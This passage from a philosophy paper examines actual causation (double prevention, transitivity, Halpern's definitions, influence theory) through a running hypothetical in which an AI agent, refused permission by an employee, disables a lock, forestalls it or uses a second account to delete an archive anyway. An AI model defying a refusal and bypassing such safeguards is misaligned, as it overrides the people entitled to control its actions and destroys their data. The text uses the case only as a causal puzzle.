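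A better counterexample would make the first conditional fragile. Suppose that there is no second shover, but an automatic prop would have caught the second pillar at any temperature except today's, at which it jams. Suzy's shove is interrupting, because the first pillar was holding up the second. But if she had shoved on a slightly warmer day, the second pillar would have stayed up. Woodward's account predicts that people will hesitate somewhat to say that the shove caused the fall. Most people would probably still say that it did, perhaps adding that the prop should have worked. This would favour Skow but not refute Woodward, who claims only that stability is one of several influences on our judgments.

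Experiments could test these predictions. According to the blog post *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the idea of stability has strongly influenced experimental research into causal judgment. In *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, Quillien, O'Neill and Henne discuss experiments by Thanawala and Erb in which the order of events affected people's judgments about a scanner set to stop a package. But someone always disconnects the scanner before it can stop the package, so every version seems to count as blocking on the narrow reading.

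### One fragile workaround or many

The two accounts also differ over agents with different resources. As a made-up example, suppose one agent has a single workaround, which succeeds in half of the circumstances that could easily have arisen that afternoon. It deletes the archive in half of those circumstances. Another agent has five workarounds, each of which succeeds in half of the same circumstances, independently of the others, and it tries them in turn until one works. It fails only if all five fail, so it deletes the archive in 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32 of the circumstances, or about 97%.

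Suppose each agent succeeds by removing a lock that has been rejecting its command. On Skow's thesis, the two cases are alike because both agents interrupted the lock. On Woodward's account, we should be more hesitant about the first agent because, although the deletion depended on its workaround, the workaround could easily have failed.

With the second agent, the deletion may not depend on the workaround that succeeded, because another might have worked in its place. Woodward sets such cases aside, but we can instead ask whether the deletion depends on the agent's going ahead after the refusal. The archive would have survived if the agent had complied, and was very likely to disappear once it went ahead. This relation is much more stable than the corresponding one for the first agent. In practice, closing the first agent's only workaround protects the archive, but closing one of the second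 agent's five still leaves it able to succeed in 15/16 of the circumstances, or about 94%.

If an agent's only workaround is to ask a second reviewer, its success depends on that person's choice. Woodward's account implies that we should be less willing to say the second request caused the deletion, particularly if the reviewer could easily have refused. For Skow, the reviewer's approval is a cause of the deletion if the lock was already holding back a waiting command, even if the reviewer could easily have refused.

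## Whether the refusal caused the act it forbade

If the employee had approved the request, the agent would not have needed a workaround. A short argument leads from this to the conclusion that the refusal caused the deletion:

1. The refusal caused the workaround.
2. The workaround caused the deletion.
3. Causation is transitive: if one event causes a second, and the second causes a third, then the first causes the third.
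4. So the refusal caused the deletion.

Line 1 seems to hold if the alternative to refusing is approving, but an agent that treats silence like a refusal would also have used its workaround if the employee had never answered. Line 2 follows from the dependence principle. Lewis built line 3 into his original theory by defining causation as a chain in which each event depends on the one before.

The conclusion is still hard to believe. An employee who said yes would have lost the archive too, and sooner. Approval would have prevented an *unauthorised* deletion, but this doesn't support the conclusion, because that description identifies the deletion partly by what the employee said about it. Hall sets aside descriptions that depend too much on an event's surroundings.

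### The short circuit

The argument is easiest to examine when the agent forestalls the lock. The equations for that case were *W* = *R*, *B* = *R* × (1 − *W*) and *E* = 1 − *B*. The workaround depends on the refusal and, given the refusal, the deletion depends on the workaround. But if we substitute the first equation into the second, we get *B* = *R* × (1 − *R*), which is 0 whether or not the employee refuses, so the lock never goes on and *E* is always 1.

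The refusal therefore triggers both the lock, which would prevent the deletion, and the workaround that defeats the lock. Skow, discussing an argument of Hall's, calls this structure a short circuit. In Hall's diagram of it, one neuron would stop the outcome if it fired, but it never can, because whatever stimulates it also blocks it.

In Hall's example, Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her. He trips over a tree root, and she breaks the window without noticing him. He would have stopped her if he hadn't tripped, and he wouldn't have tripped if he hadn't set out. If dependence is enough for causation and causation is transitive, Billy's attempt to stop Suzy helped cause the window to break. Hall calls this conclusion silly. Billy closely resembles the employee, since both acted to prevent what happened.

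Hitchcock's *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (2001) takes another example from an early draft of Hall's paper. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but nobody would say that the boulder saved his life. He survives if the boulder doesn't fall or if he ducks, so the equation has the same form as the archive's.

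| First event | Threat to the outcome | What cancels the threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee refuses | The lock | The workaround | The agent deletes the archive |
| Billy sets out | Billy's reaching Suzy | The tree root trips him | The window breaks |
| The boulder falls | The boulder's hitting the hiker | He ducks | He survives |
| Enemy's alarm clock rings | Enemy's attack on Suzy | Billy shoots him down | Suzy bombs the target |

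The last row is a detail Hall adds to the bomber story. If the alarm clock had not woken Enemy, he would have been nowhere near Billy's guns. By the same reasoning, the alarm clock is a cause of the bombing.

Michael McDermott's dog-bite example has a slightly different structure. A right-handed terrorist has to press a detonator at noon. Shortly before noon a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused the left-handed press, which caused the explosion, but the bite doesn't seem to have caused the explosion. The bite rules out one way of pressing the button and the terrorist uses another, much as an agent bypasses a refusal by using a second account. No barrier is put in place and then removed, as a lock would be.

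Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, counts the dog bite as double prevention, a wider use of the term than the strict reading allows. On the strict reading, the puzzle about the refusal extends beyond double prevention, because it also arises when the agent removes no barrier.

### Giving up transitivity

Hitchcock accepts the boulder and the dog bite as counterexamples and rejects line 3. He argues that we have no independent need for transitivity, though he doesn't claim to have refuted it conclusively.

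Lewis seemed to need transitivity for cases with backups. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and his supervisor would have fired if the trainee hadn't. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, but Lewis can connect them in two steps. The bullet's flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because if the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the trainee would still have fired and the supervisor would still have held back. Hitchcock gets the same result without transitivity by holding fixed that the supervisor didn't shoot.

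He adds that defenders of transitivity must assume that our causal judgment is very uneven. We easily see that the trainee caused the death, even though on Lewis's account this requires imagining a bullet vanishing. Yet we supposedly fail to see that the boulder saved the hiker, although the event in the middle of that chain is obvious. Hitchcock's own test agrees with common sense that the boulder did not save the hiker, at least in his simplest model of the case.

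Transitivity may seem obvious only because most causal chains are simple. In a simple chain, the last event depends on the first as well as on the middle one, so we can call the first event a cause without relying on transitivity.

Broadbent also rejects transitivity, but he thinks this leaves something unexplained. Touching isn't transitive either. If one box touches a second and the second touches a third, that doesn't settle whether the first touches the third. But when a player strikes the white ball and it knocks the red into the pocket, the strike causes the red to go in *by* causing the white to hit it. If causation isn't transitive, we need to know why the first event in the chain causes the last in this case but not in the archive's.

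Broadbent proposes that an event is a cause only if it would not have happened had its effect not happened. If the archive had survived the afternoon, the natural explanation would be that the agent hadn't carried out its workaround, not that the employee had never refused. The workaround therefore meets Broadbent's condition and the refusal doesn't.

The test also explains why the links don't combine to make the refusal a cause of the deletion. If the employee would still have refused without the workaround, the archive survives, but removing the workaround does not remove the refusal. If the employee would not have refused, the agent deletes the archive with permission. Neither case connects both the deletion to the workaround and the workaround to the refusal.

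However, Broadbent's test relies on the backward reasoning that Lewis and Hall exclude. He defends such reasoning by pointing out that we can work out where a rock must have started as well as where it will land. His test is also very demanding. If a forest fire had not happened, the oxygen would presumably still have been there, so the oxygen, like the refusal, fails the test. Broadbent is content with a selective notion of cause, but the egalitarian notion counts the oxygen as a cause. Someone who wants a complete list of the deletion's causes therefore can't use his test to exclude the refusal.

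### Denying that the workaround is a cause

Another way out is to keep transitivity and reject line 2. On Hall's view, production is transitive but dependence is not. Suppose the agent removes a lock while its command waits in the queue. The refusal helped produce the workaround, but the deletion only depends on the workaround. Lines 1 and 2 then use "caused" in different senses, so transitivity can't connect them. This neatly explains what goes wrong with the alarm clock and with Billy's trip.

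It doesn't work for bypassing. If the agent reads the refusal and sends a delete command from a second account, signals run unbroken from the employee's answer to the command, and from the command to the archive. Both links look like production, so Hall's principles seem to make the refusal one of the deletion's producers. The same is true if the agent removes the lock and waits for confirmation before sending its command. Yet the refusal seems no more to blame for the deletion in these cases than in the first.

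The philosopher L. A. Paul has a reply that suits bypassing better. She holds that causes and effects are aspects of events. The dog bite caused the button press to be left-handed, but the explosion resulted from its being a press, regardless of which hand the terrorist used. Likewise, the refusal caused the command to come from the second account, but the deletion resulted from its being a valid delete command. The aspect that the refusal caused is not the aspect that caused the deletion, so transitivity does not link the refusal to the deletion.

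Hall, whom Broadbent quotes, answers by changing the story so that the bitten man orders an underling to press the button. The bite caused the order and the order caused the explosion, but the bite still didn't cause the explosion. Calling the order and the button press two versions of one event would be strained. The same difficulty arises when an agent responds to a refusal by getting a second agent to send the command. The boulder is also a problem for Paul's reply, because ducking affects the hiker's heartbeat and breathing. These are aspects of his survival, so the chain from the boulder to his survival stays connected.

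### Accepting the conclusion

Lewis accepted conclusions like line 4. According to Broadbent, he argued that anyone who allows causes with backups has no reason to object. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter even though Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise. So we can't conclude that the refusal didn't cause the archive's deletion just because the archive would have disappeared anyway.

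Broadbent replies that this ignores why we accept causes with backups. We accept them because it seems obvious that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. It seems about as obvious that the dog bite did not cause the explosion, so if we count the first judgment as evidence, we should count the second too.

Someone who accepts line 4 therefore has to explain why it sounds so wrong. It isn't convincing to say that the refusal is a real cause that nobody would bother to mention, like the oxygen in a fire, because we usually leave out causes that are remote, ordinary or already known. The dog bite was recent and unusual, and most listeners would not have known about it. A refusal an hour before the deletion is not remote, and an investigator would write it down first.

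A better explanation resembles Hall's reply about the April rain. Refusals generally protect archives and boulders generally endanger hikers, so saying the opposite about any single case sounds perverse. But this doesn't explain why the conclusion about the dog bite sounds just as bad, since dog bites have no general tendency to prevent explosions. Giving up transitivity is the only one of these responses that treats every workaround the same way, and its drawbacks seem smaller than those of the others.

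### A refusal that held for an hour

Skow thinks transitivity can survive, because short circuits involve only blocking double prevention. The preventer in a short circuit is stopped before it begins to prevent anything. Skow calls this blocking and doesn't count it as causation. On his view, the tree root did not cause the window to break, so the chain from Billy's running to the broken window is not a chain of causes.

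To test this, Skow tries to build a short circuit with interrupting double prevention. Suzy drops a branch above a bottle, and Billy runs to catch it. On the way he kicks a basketball, which bounces off a tree and back towards him. He catches the branch and holds it for a moment, but the ball hits him and he drops the branch, which breaks the bottle. Here Skow says that Billy's running *was* a cause of the branch's fall and of the breakage, so transitivity gives the right answer.

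He doesn't argue for this judgment, and not everyone will share it. In both stories, Billy was trying to save the bottle, and it would have broken without him. But in the second, the branch fell from his hands, which could not have happened if he had stayed where he was.

In a slower version of the archive case, the employee's refusal puts a lock on the archive at 2 pm, and the lock rejects the agent's command once a minute for an hour. The rejections prompt the agent to disable the lock at 3 pm, and the command runs at 3:01. Under Skow's thesis, disabling the lock, a case of interrupting, is a cause of the deletion. The refusal caused the lock to go on, and the lock's rejections caused the agent to disable it, so if causation is transitive, the refusal is also a cause of the deletion.

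If the agent had instead forestalled the lock at 2 pm, the refusal would not have caused the deletion by this route. So the refusal counts as a cause of the archive's loss if it protected the archive for an hour, but not if it never protected it. Skow could avoid this uncomfortable result by treating transitivity as a rule of thumb, which he says would be enough for his purposes.

In Bennett's example, April rain delayed a forest fire from May to June, much as the refusal delayed the deletion from 2 pm to 3:01. Skow denies that the rain caused the June fire, so he needs a reason to treat the refusal differently.

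Considered only as a delay, the refusal is like the rain. It prevented a deletion at 2 pm that would have left nothing to delete at 3:01, and because the earlier deletion never happened, this is blocking. But the refusal also provoked the agent into disabling the lock, whereas the rain did nothing to bring on the lightning in June. If the rain had wrecked some huts, and people burning the ruined timber in June had set the forest alight, the rain would be a cause of the June fire by an ordinary chain, even though it had also saved the forest in May. On Skow's thesis, a refusal is therefore a cause of what it delays only if it also provokes something that brings the outcome about.

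### Delaying and causing

The comparison with the rain raises a doubt about whether the same deletion would have happened without the refusal. Hall points out that the June fire is not the fire that would have burned in May. If the deletion at 3:01 is likewise a different event from the one that approval would have allowed, it depends on the refusal. The refusal is then a cause by the dependence principle alone, without transitivity.

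Lewis thinks we have no settled view about when a delayed event is still the same event. In *Causation as Influence*, he mentions postponing a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very talk to take place. The delay probably changed the discussion a good deal, though. People also speak of postponing a deletion, which suggests that the same deletion could have happened earlier, but someone could reasonably describe the earlier and later deletions as different events.

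Few people would want to say that delaying an event causes it. Hall quotes an earlier passage in which Lewis considers a doctor who delays a patient's death from 4:08 to 4:12. Lewis thought it plainly unacceptable to say that the doctor caused the death, and asked who would dare to be a doctor if that were right. The employee who refuses is in a similar position.

Lewis later decided to count delayers as causes. Bennett also gave up his earlier view that something that makes an event happen earlier is a cause of it, while something that makes it happen later is not. Lewis suggests that delayers confuse us because they often prevent an early version of an event and thereby allow a later one. When asked whether a delayer prevented the event or caused it, we say "prevented" because we forget that it could have done both. The refusal fits this description because it prevented a deletion at 2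 pm and thereby allowed one at 3:01.

### What the refusal did cause

Lewis's later theory avoids having to decide whether the early and late deletions are the same event. Under this theory, causation depends on more than whether an effect would have happened. C influences E if there is a substantial range of different ways C could have gone, none too far from what actually happened, and at least some of them would have changed whether, when or how E happened. C causes E if a chain of influence leads from C to E.

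Jovanovic (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, illustrates influence with Suzy's throw. If she had thrown earlier, the bottle would have broken earlier, and if she had thrown at a different angle, the glass would have flown off differently. Lewis compares looking for influence to wiggling one part of a complicated machine to see what else moves.

We can vary the employee's answer in the same way. We made up the times in the table, assuming an agent that always finds a way around a refusal.

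| Employee's answer | When the agent deletes the archive | How |
|---|---|---|
| Approves at 2:00 | 2:01 | By the permitted route |
| Refuses at 2:00 (actual) | 3:01 | After disabling the lock |
| Refuses at 2:20 | 3:21 | After disabling the lock |
| Refuses at 2:00, but only for the agent's own account | 2:05 | From a second account |

The time and manner of the deletion vary with the answer, so the refusal influences the deletion. On Lewis's theory, the refusal is therefore a cause of the deletion, and would be even without line 3.

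Lewis recognised that treating causation as influence risks counting too many things as causes. A distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, and so affects how the bottle breaks. Lewis thinks we may ignore such differences because they are negligible. A delay of an hour isn't negligible, so this reply doesn't exclude the refusal. But he also mentions a poisoning victim who has eaten a large dinner, which slows the poison and delays his death. We wouldn't ordinarily count the dinner as a cause of his death, and the refusal seems very similar to it.

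Other philosophers reject the theory altogether. *Causation, influence, and effluence* argues that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. If influence isn't sufficient, the table shows that the refusal made a difference to the deletion, but not that it caused the deletion.

On most views, the refusal still caused the workaround, because the agent acted in response to it. Under a veto rule, it also closed the permitted route, though anyone who denies that absences can be effects would instead say that it prevented the agent from using that route. On these views, the refusal also explains why the deletion took place at 3:01 and not an hour earlier, and why the agent had to disable a lock first. The remaining dispute is over whether an event that affects when and how something happens is thereby a cause of its happening.

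### Influence without control

None of this gave the employee control over whether the archive survived the afternoon. To control whether something happens, a person needs one available option that would lead to it and another that would not. The archive is gone at the end of every row of the table, so with this agent, the employee could choose between an early and a late deletion, or between a permitted and a forbidden route, but could not save the archive.

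Causation doesn't require control in this sense. The trainee assassin caused the victim's death, although the victim would have died whether or not the trainee fired. So even if line 4 is true, it doesn't follow that the employee could have prevented the deletion by answering differently. The agent did have that control, since the archive would have survived if the agent had complied.

How much control the employee had depends on how we specify the outcome. The archive still existed at 2:30 pm, and it would not have if the employee had approved the request. The employee therefore controlled whether the archive existed at 2:30, but not whether it existed at 3:01. If a colleague copied the records at 2:30, the company still has them partly because the employee refused.

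## How the verdict depends on the variables in the model

Given a model of the afternoon, we can use a formal definition of actual cause to calculate whether the refusal caused the deletion. This may not settle the dispute, because two accurate models of the same afternoon can lead to opposite verdicts.

### Halpern's modified definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition he had developed with Pearl. On the new version, one or more variables' having certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

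1. The variables do have those values, and the outcome does occur.
2. We can give those variables other values, and hold some set H of further variables at their actual values, so that the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller selection of the variables meets conditions 1 and 2.

In symbols, condition 2 is (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, H ← h] ¬φ. Here M is the model, u is whatever the model takes as given from outside, X is the supposed cause, and φ is the outcome. The formula means that φ does not occur if the intervention in square brackets sets X to another value x′ and holds H at its actual value h.

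If H, the set of variables held fixed, is empty, condition 2 is the simple test of dependence, so anything on which the outcome depends is a cause. Holding variables fixed helps the definition handle cases with backups, such as the bomber's second escort. Condition 3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

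Earlier versions also let us hold variables at values they didn't actually have, and needed a further condition to rule out some unwanted causes. Allowing only actual values changes the verdict on two familiar cases. In one, two assassins each put a full dose of poison in a cup. We can't hold one dose absent while testing the other, so neither dose is a cause by itself, but the pair is. Halpern calls each dose "part of a cause", and thinks that what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

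The other case is the idle veto, which the employee made after the agent had dropped its plan. The veto alone is no longer a cause of the archive's survival. But it is part of a cause, because the archive would have disappeared if the employee had not vetoed the deletion and the agent had also gone ahead. Halpern finds the matching verdict about the unneeded antidote fairly reasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ.

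### Registering the refusal

Suppose the agent forestalls the lock, so that *W* = *R*, *B* = *R* × (1 − *W*) and *E* = 1 − *B*. The actual values are *R* = 1, *W* = 1, *B* = 0 and *E* = 1. The table shows the results of the relevant interventions.

| Intervention | *W* | *B* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set *W* to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set *R* to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set *R* to 0, hold *W* at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
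| Set *R* to 0, hold *B* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The archive would survive if the agent made no attempt to stop the lock, so the workaround is a cause of the deletion. The refusal is not a cause, because the deletion doesn't depend on it whatever we hold fixed. This is true even if we hold both *W* and *B* fixed, since *B* = 0 already guarantees the deletion. Most people would also say that the refusal is not a cause.

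Now add one detail. The lock does not respond to the employee directly but to an entry in the storage system, so let *T* be 1 if the system registers a refusal. The equations become:

- *T* = *R*
- *W* = *R*
- *B* = *T* × (1 − *W*)
- *E* = 1 − *B*

If we hold *T* at its actual value of 1 and set *R* to 0, then *W* is 0, *B* is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and *E* is 0. The refusal is now a cause of the deletion.

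The calculation describes a possible mishap in which the employee approves the request but the system registers a refusal by mistake. The agent has permission and does nothing to stop the lock, so the lock goes on and the archive survives. Compared with that mishap, the actual refusal was worse for the archive because it alerted the agent.

Disabling gives the same result. If the model includes the lock's state only at 2:10 and 2:50, the refusal is not a cause. But suppose we add a variable for its state at 2:30, after the lock has prompted the agent and before the agent disables it. We can then hold the lock on at 2:30 while supposing that the employee never refused and the agent never reacted. The archive survives under these conditions, so adding the variable makes the refusal a cause.

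Under this definition, adding variables can create single causes but can't remove them, provided the additions don't change what the model implies about the old variables. This is because anything we held fixed to show that something was a cause can still be held fixed in the larger model. A modeller who wants the refusal to count as a cause can therefore keep adding variables until it does.

The older versions of the definition are even less stable. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) cites a 2016 proof by Halpern that a verdict can alternate endlessly between "cause" and "not a cause" as the model gains variables, unless assumptions about normality prevent this. It attributes the alternation to the extra condition that the modified definition drops.

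The verdict also depends on what the agent reacts to. If it reads the system's entry rather than the employee's answer, then *W* = *T*. Holding *T* at 1 now keeps *W* at 1, so the lock stays off and the refusal is not a cause. But the refusal becomes a cause again if we add a variable for the message that carries the entry to the lock, because we can hold that message fixed without affecting the agent. The refusal counts as a cause when the model includes a variable that is part of the threat but not part of what cancels it.

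### The railway switch and the obliging poisoner

The problem arises even without added detail when an agent bypasses the refusal. In that model *P* = 1 − *R*, *Q* = *R* and *E* = max(*P*, *Q*), where *R* is the refusal, *P* is deletion by the permitted route, *Q* is deletion by the other route and *E* is the deletion of the archive. If we hold *P* at its actual value of 0 and set *R* to 0, the agent uses neither route and the archive survives, so the refusal is a cause of the deletion.

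We can describe the same events with a single variable, *Route*, whose values are "permitted", "other" and "none". The agent deletes the archive unless *Route* is "none". If the employee approves, *Route* changes from "other" to "permitted" and the agent still deletes the archive. It also does so if we hold *Route* at "other", so the refusal is not a cause. The workaround is still a cause, because the archive would have survived if *Route* had been "none". Without the value "none", the agent would delete the archive whatever the value of *Route*, and the workaround would not be a cause either.

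This is a version of Hall's railway switch. An engineer flips a switch, and an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch doesn't seem to cause the arrival. Halpern compares three models of the story, which differ in the variables between the flip and the arrival.

| Variables between the flip and the arrival | Is the flip a cause of the arrival? |
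|---|---|
| One for which track the train takes | No |
| Two, for whether each track is blocked | No |
| Two, for whether the train travels on each track | Yes |

In the last model, if we hold fixed that the train does not travel on the left-hand track and suppose that the engineer leaves the switch alone, the train is on neither track and never arrives. The result is different if the variables represent whether each track is blocked. Both tracks are actually clear, and if we hold them clear, the train arrives whether or not the engineer flips the switch. In the archive case, the variables could likewise represent either whether each route is open or whether the agent uses it.

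An example of Hitchcock's shows the trouble with short circuits just as clearly. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives:

- *Poison* = *Antidote*
- *Survives* = max(1 − *Poison*, *Antidote*)

If we hold *Poison* at 1 and set *Antidote* to 0, *Survives* is max(0, 0) = 0. The antidote is therefore a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition, although it only neutralised a threat that it had provoked.

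The refusal has the same structure, but the poison has its own variable from the start, whereas the threat to the deletion gets one only when we add *T*. The hiker who ducks is an intermediate case. If the model has variables only for the boulder's fall, the ducking and his survival, the fall does not count as a cause of his survival. If we add a variable for whether the boulder comes towards his head, we can hold it fixed while supposing that no boulder fell and he never ducked. The fall then counts as a cause of his survival.

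### What makes a choice of variables better

One response is to trust only the verdicts of good models. Several reasonable standards exist for judging whether a model is good, and an engineer could check some of them.

A good model correctly predicts what would happen under interventions. Whether the agent reacts to the employee or to the system's entry is a matter of fact. An engineer could use a test system to enter a refusal that nobody had made and see what the agent does. If it starts a workaround, *W* = *T* is right and *W* = *R* is wrong.

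The variables should also stand for steps the system really takes, because adding variables can change the verdict. Halpern makes this point about forest fires, and it applies to refusals too. Suppose two reviewers both refuse, and either refusal is enough to keep the lock on. If the model has variables only for the refusals and the lock, the pair of refusals is a cause of the lock's staying on, but neither refusal is a cause by itself. This changes if we add three variables for the ground on which the lock stays on: the first reviewer's refusal only, the second's only, or both. We can then hold the two "only" variables at their actual value of 0, so removing either refusal leaves no ground for the lock to stay on, and each refusal is a cause by itself.

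If we add only the variable for "the second reviewer's refusal only", the first refusal is a cause and the second is not part of one. Halpern considers this a strength of his definition, because the variables in a model show which details we care about. That is a good defence if the system consults the second reviewer only when the first has not refused, since the asymmetric model then describes how the lock works. If the system treats both reviewers alike, the model contains a difference that does not exist in the system.

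The values of the outcome variable should match the question. Lee and Bareinboim give an example in which Alice and Bob each send a file to a server that keeps only the first file it receives. If we ask why the server holds Alice's file, only her sending it is a cause, but if we ask why the server holds any file at all, both people's actions are causes. For the archive, we could give *E* three values, for survival, permitted deletion and forbidden deletion. The refusal is then a cause of the forbidden deletion on every definition considered here, because approval would have led to a permitted one. But these values don't match the question of why the records are gone, which doesn't depend on whether their deletion was permitted.

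Finally, a model should include only possibilities that we are willing to take seriously. Hitchcock left the wall behind the fielder out of the model for this reason. We would have the same reason to leave out *T* if the system could not register the wrong answer.

But software does register wrong answers. *T* also stands for a real step, distinct from the refusal, that an engineer can intervene on. By these standards, the model with *T* is better than the one without it because it describes more of what happened, but its verdict seems worse.

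According to Lee and Bareinboim, Hall has called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. They disagree, and hold that disputes about actual causes are disputes about which model better represents the situation. This is a good reply when two models conflict, as they do over whether the agent reads the employee's answer or the system's entry. It doesn't help with *T*, because everything the smaller model implies is also true in the larger one, so a difference in verdicts can't reflect a disagreement about what happened that afternoon. If the verdict on the refusal still changes, the definition seems to be at fault.

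### Excluding abnormal possibilities

Halpern's own remedy for the poisoner is to use the normality ranking he developed with Hitchcock and consider only imagined situations at least as normal as the actual one. To make the antidote a cause of survival, we had to imagine the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote, which contradicts the story. Halpern considers this much less normal than what actually happened, so he excludes it. He also excludes the situation in which the train is on neither track, for the same reason.

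The ranking helps less when what actually happened is abnormal. In this case, an agent defied a refusal. To make the refusal a cause in the model with *T*, we imagine that the system misregisters an approval and that the agent then behaves well. If the imagined and actual situations can't be ranked against each other, the refusal is not a cause. But if employees often tick the wrong box and agents almost never defy a refusal, the imagined situation is more normal than the actual one, and the refusal is a cause of the deletion.

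Bypassing is harder still, because we have to imagine that the employee approves the request and the agent deletes nothing. It is hard to see why this should be less normal than defying a refusal. Agents presumably drop permitted tasks for many innocent reasons, and dropping one breaks no rule. This also counts against the argument that it is abnormal because an agent with permission would have used it, just as a train has to be on one track or the other.

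So the verdict on this refusal can depend on how often other employees tick the wrong box. That might be acceptable in a theory of which causes people mention, but it is much less attractive in a theory of what caused the deletion.

Rankings also don't solve every version of the switch. Halpern credits Schumacher with the case in which both tracks are blocked and the train doesn't arrive. The older definitions imply that flipping the switch caused the failure, because the train would have arrived by the left-hand track if that track had been clear and the engineer had left the switch alone. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so a ranking can't exclude this possibility. The modified definition avoids the problem without a ranking, because under it we can't suppose that a blocked track is clear.

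### Asking whether the alternative would have done the same

Another remedy is to compare the refusal with approval. If approval would also have brought about the deletion, the employee's answer only determined how the deletion happened. Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens made this idea part of a definition in 2018, and Lee and Bareinboim restate that definition along with several competing ones.

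Beckers and Vennekens's definition of causation relies on the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). One event directly contributes to another if it belongs to a set of actual events that is sufficient for the other, and the rest of the set would not have been sufficient without it. An event is a cause if a chain of direct contributions leads from it to the outcome, and some alternative to the event would not have started such a chain to the same outcome.

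When the agent forestalls the lock, a chain leads from the refusal through the workaround and the absence of the lock to the deletion. But the employee's approval would have been sufficient to keep the lock off, and the absence of the lock would have been sufficient for the deletion. The refusal is not a cause, since both answers lead to the deletion. Adding *T* only lengthens the chain from approval to deletion, so the verdict doesn't change. The refusal is also not a cause when the agent bypasses the lock, because approval would have led to the deletion by the permitted route. The workaround remains a cause in both cases, since without it the archive would have survived.

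These verdicts are attractive, but the same condition excludes causes that have backups. On this definition, Suzy's throw is not a cause of the bottle's shattering, because her not throwing would have been part of a chain to the shattering through Billy's rock. The same problem arises for the persistent agent, which takes down the lock but would have used another route if the lock had held. Leaving the lock alone would have led to the deletion by that route, so taking it down does not count as a cause of the deletion, even though the archive was deleted through the open lock.

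Beckers's 2021 counterfactual NESS definition restores these causes by comparing paths. The alternative must not lead to the outcome along the same path as the actual cause, or along any part of that path. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered through Billy's rock, which is not on the path from her throw. Her throw therefore counts as a cause again, as does taking down the lock.

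The refusal acts as a switch between two routes to the deletion, since approval would have led to it by the other route. The refusal is a cause of the deletion whenever the model has a separate variable for each route. It is not a cause if a single variable, *Route*, represents both, because refusal and approval then lead to the deletion along the same path in the model.

When the agent forestalls the lock, the verdict may also depend on whether the model includes *T*. The refusal's path runs from *R* through *W* and *B* to *E*. With *T* in the model, approval would have led to the deletion through *T* and *B*. The refusal is a cause because *T* is not on its path. Without *T*, approval would have led from *R* through *B* to *E*. Whether the refusal is then a cause depends on whether a path that skips *W* counts as part of the path that includes it. If it does, the refusal is a cause only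 when the model includes *T*, which represents the system registering it.

### Removing information

We can also ask whether a cause is enough for its effect, instead of asking what would have happened without it. We keep the equations and remove facts about what happened until the remaining facts no longer settle whether the agent deletes the archive. We then put the supposed cause back and check whether the deletion follows. The deletion must still follow when we hold any of the other actual facts fixed, and it must not follow in the same way from the absence of the supposed cause.

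When the agent forestalls the lock, the three equations guarantee the deletion, whatever the employee says. No matter how many facts we remove, whether the deletion occurs never becomes an open question. Under this test, then, nothing counts as a cause of the deletion, not even the workaround.

We can repair this by allowing for an agent that complies. Let *D* be 1 if the agent is willing to defy a refusal, so that *W* = *R* × *D*. The equations now leave open whether the archive is deleted, because the agent might comply with a refusal. If we put the workaround back, the lock stays off and the deletion follows, so the workaround is a cause. If we put only the refusal back, whether the archive is deleted still depends on *D*. If we keep *D* = 1 from the start, the equations already imply that the agent deletes the archive whatever the employee says. So the refusal is not a cause, with or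 without *T*.

Most people would want these verdicts. But the workaround counts as a cause only if the model includes the possibility that the agent complies, so the verdict again depends on what we put in the model. That requirement seems fair in this case, since anyone who investigates the deletion will want to know whether the agent could have acted otherwise.

### Limiting what may be held fixed

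Lee and Bareinboim try to separate switches from backups without a normality ranking. They limit *which* variables we may hold fixed. A variable qualifies only if it would keep its actual value when we change the supposed cause and nothing else. On the other hand, we may hold such a variable at any value, including one it did not have. Their definition, which they call productive actual causation, has three conditions:

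1. The outcome fails to occur when we change the cause and hold the chosen variables fixed, and no smaller set of changes could have prevented it.
2. A path leads from the cause to the outcome, and every event along it both changes when we make these changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. If the cause had taken its alternative value instead, that value would not have met conditions 1 and 2 for the same outcome.

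If we change *R* to 0 and nothing else, *T* and *W* also change, so we may not hold either of them fixed. *B* would still be 0, so we may hold it fixed, even at 1. But if the lock is on, it saves the archive whatever the employee said, so changing the refusal adds nothing and condition 1 excludes this case. The refusal is therefore not a cause, whether or not the model includes *T*. The paper's appendix applies the same reasoning to Hall's short circuit of neurons and gets the same result. When the agent bypasses the refusal, *P* and *Q* both change with *R*, so there is no useful variable to hold fixed, and the refusal is again not a cause.

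The workaround meets all three conditions. If the agent had not prevented the lock, it would have been applied and the archive would have survived. The appendix also covers the story of the bomber and her fighter escort, in which the escort's action counts as a cause of the target's destruction.

The word "production" is misleading here. In the bomber story, the path from the fighter to the target runs through the interceptor's not attacking, and condition 2 requires that absence to be a cause. The definition also counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of its death, as Lee and Bareinboim say every purely structural definition does. Hall introduced production to describe a relation that Billy's shot does not have to the bombing. Someone who denies that double prevention is production in Hall's sense need not change their mind because of a definition that counts absences as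 links in the chain.

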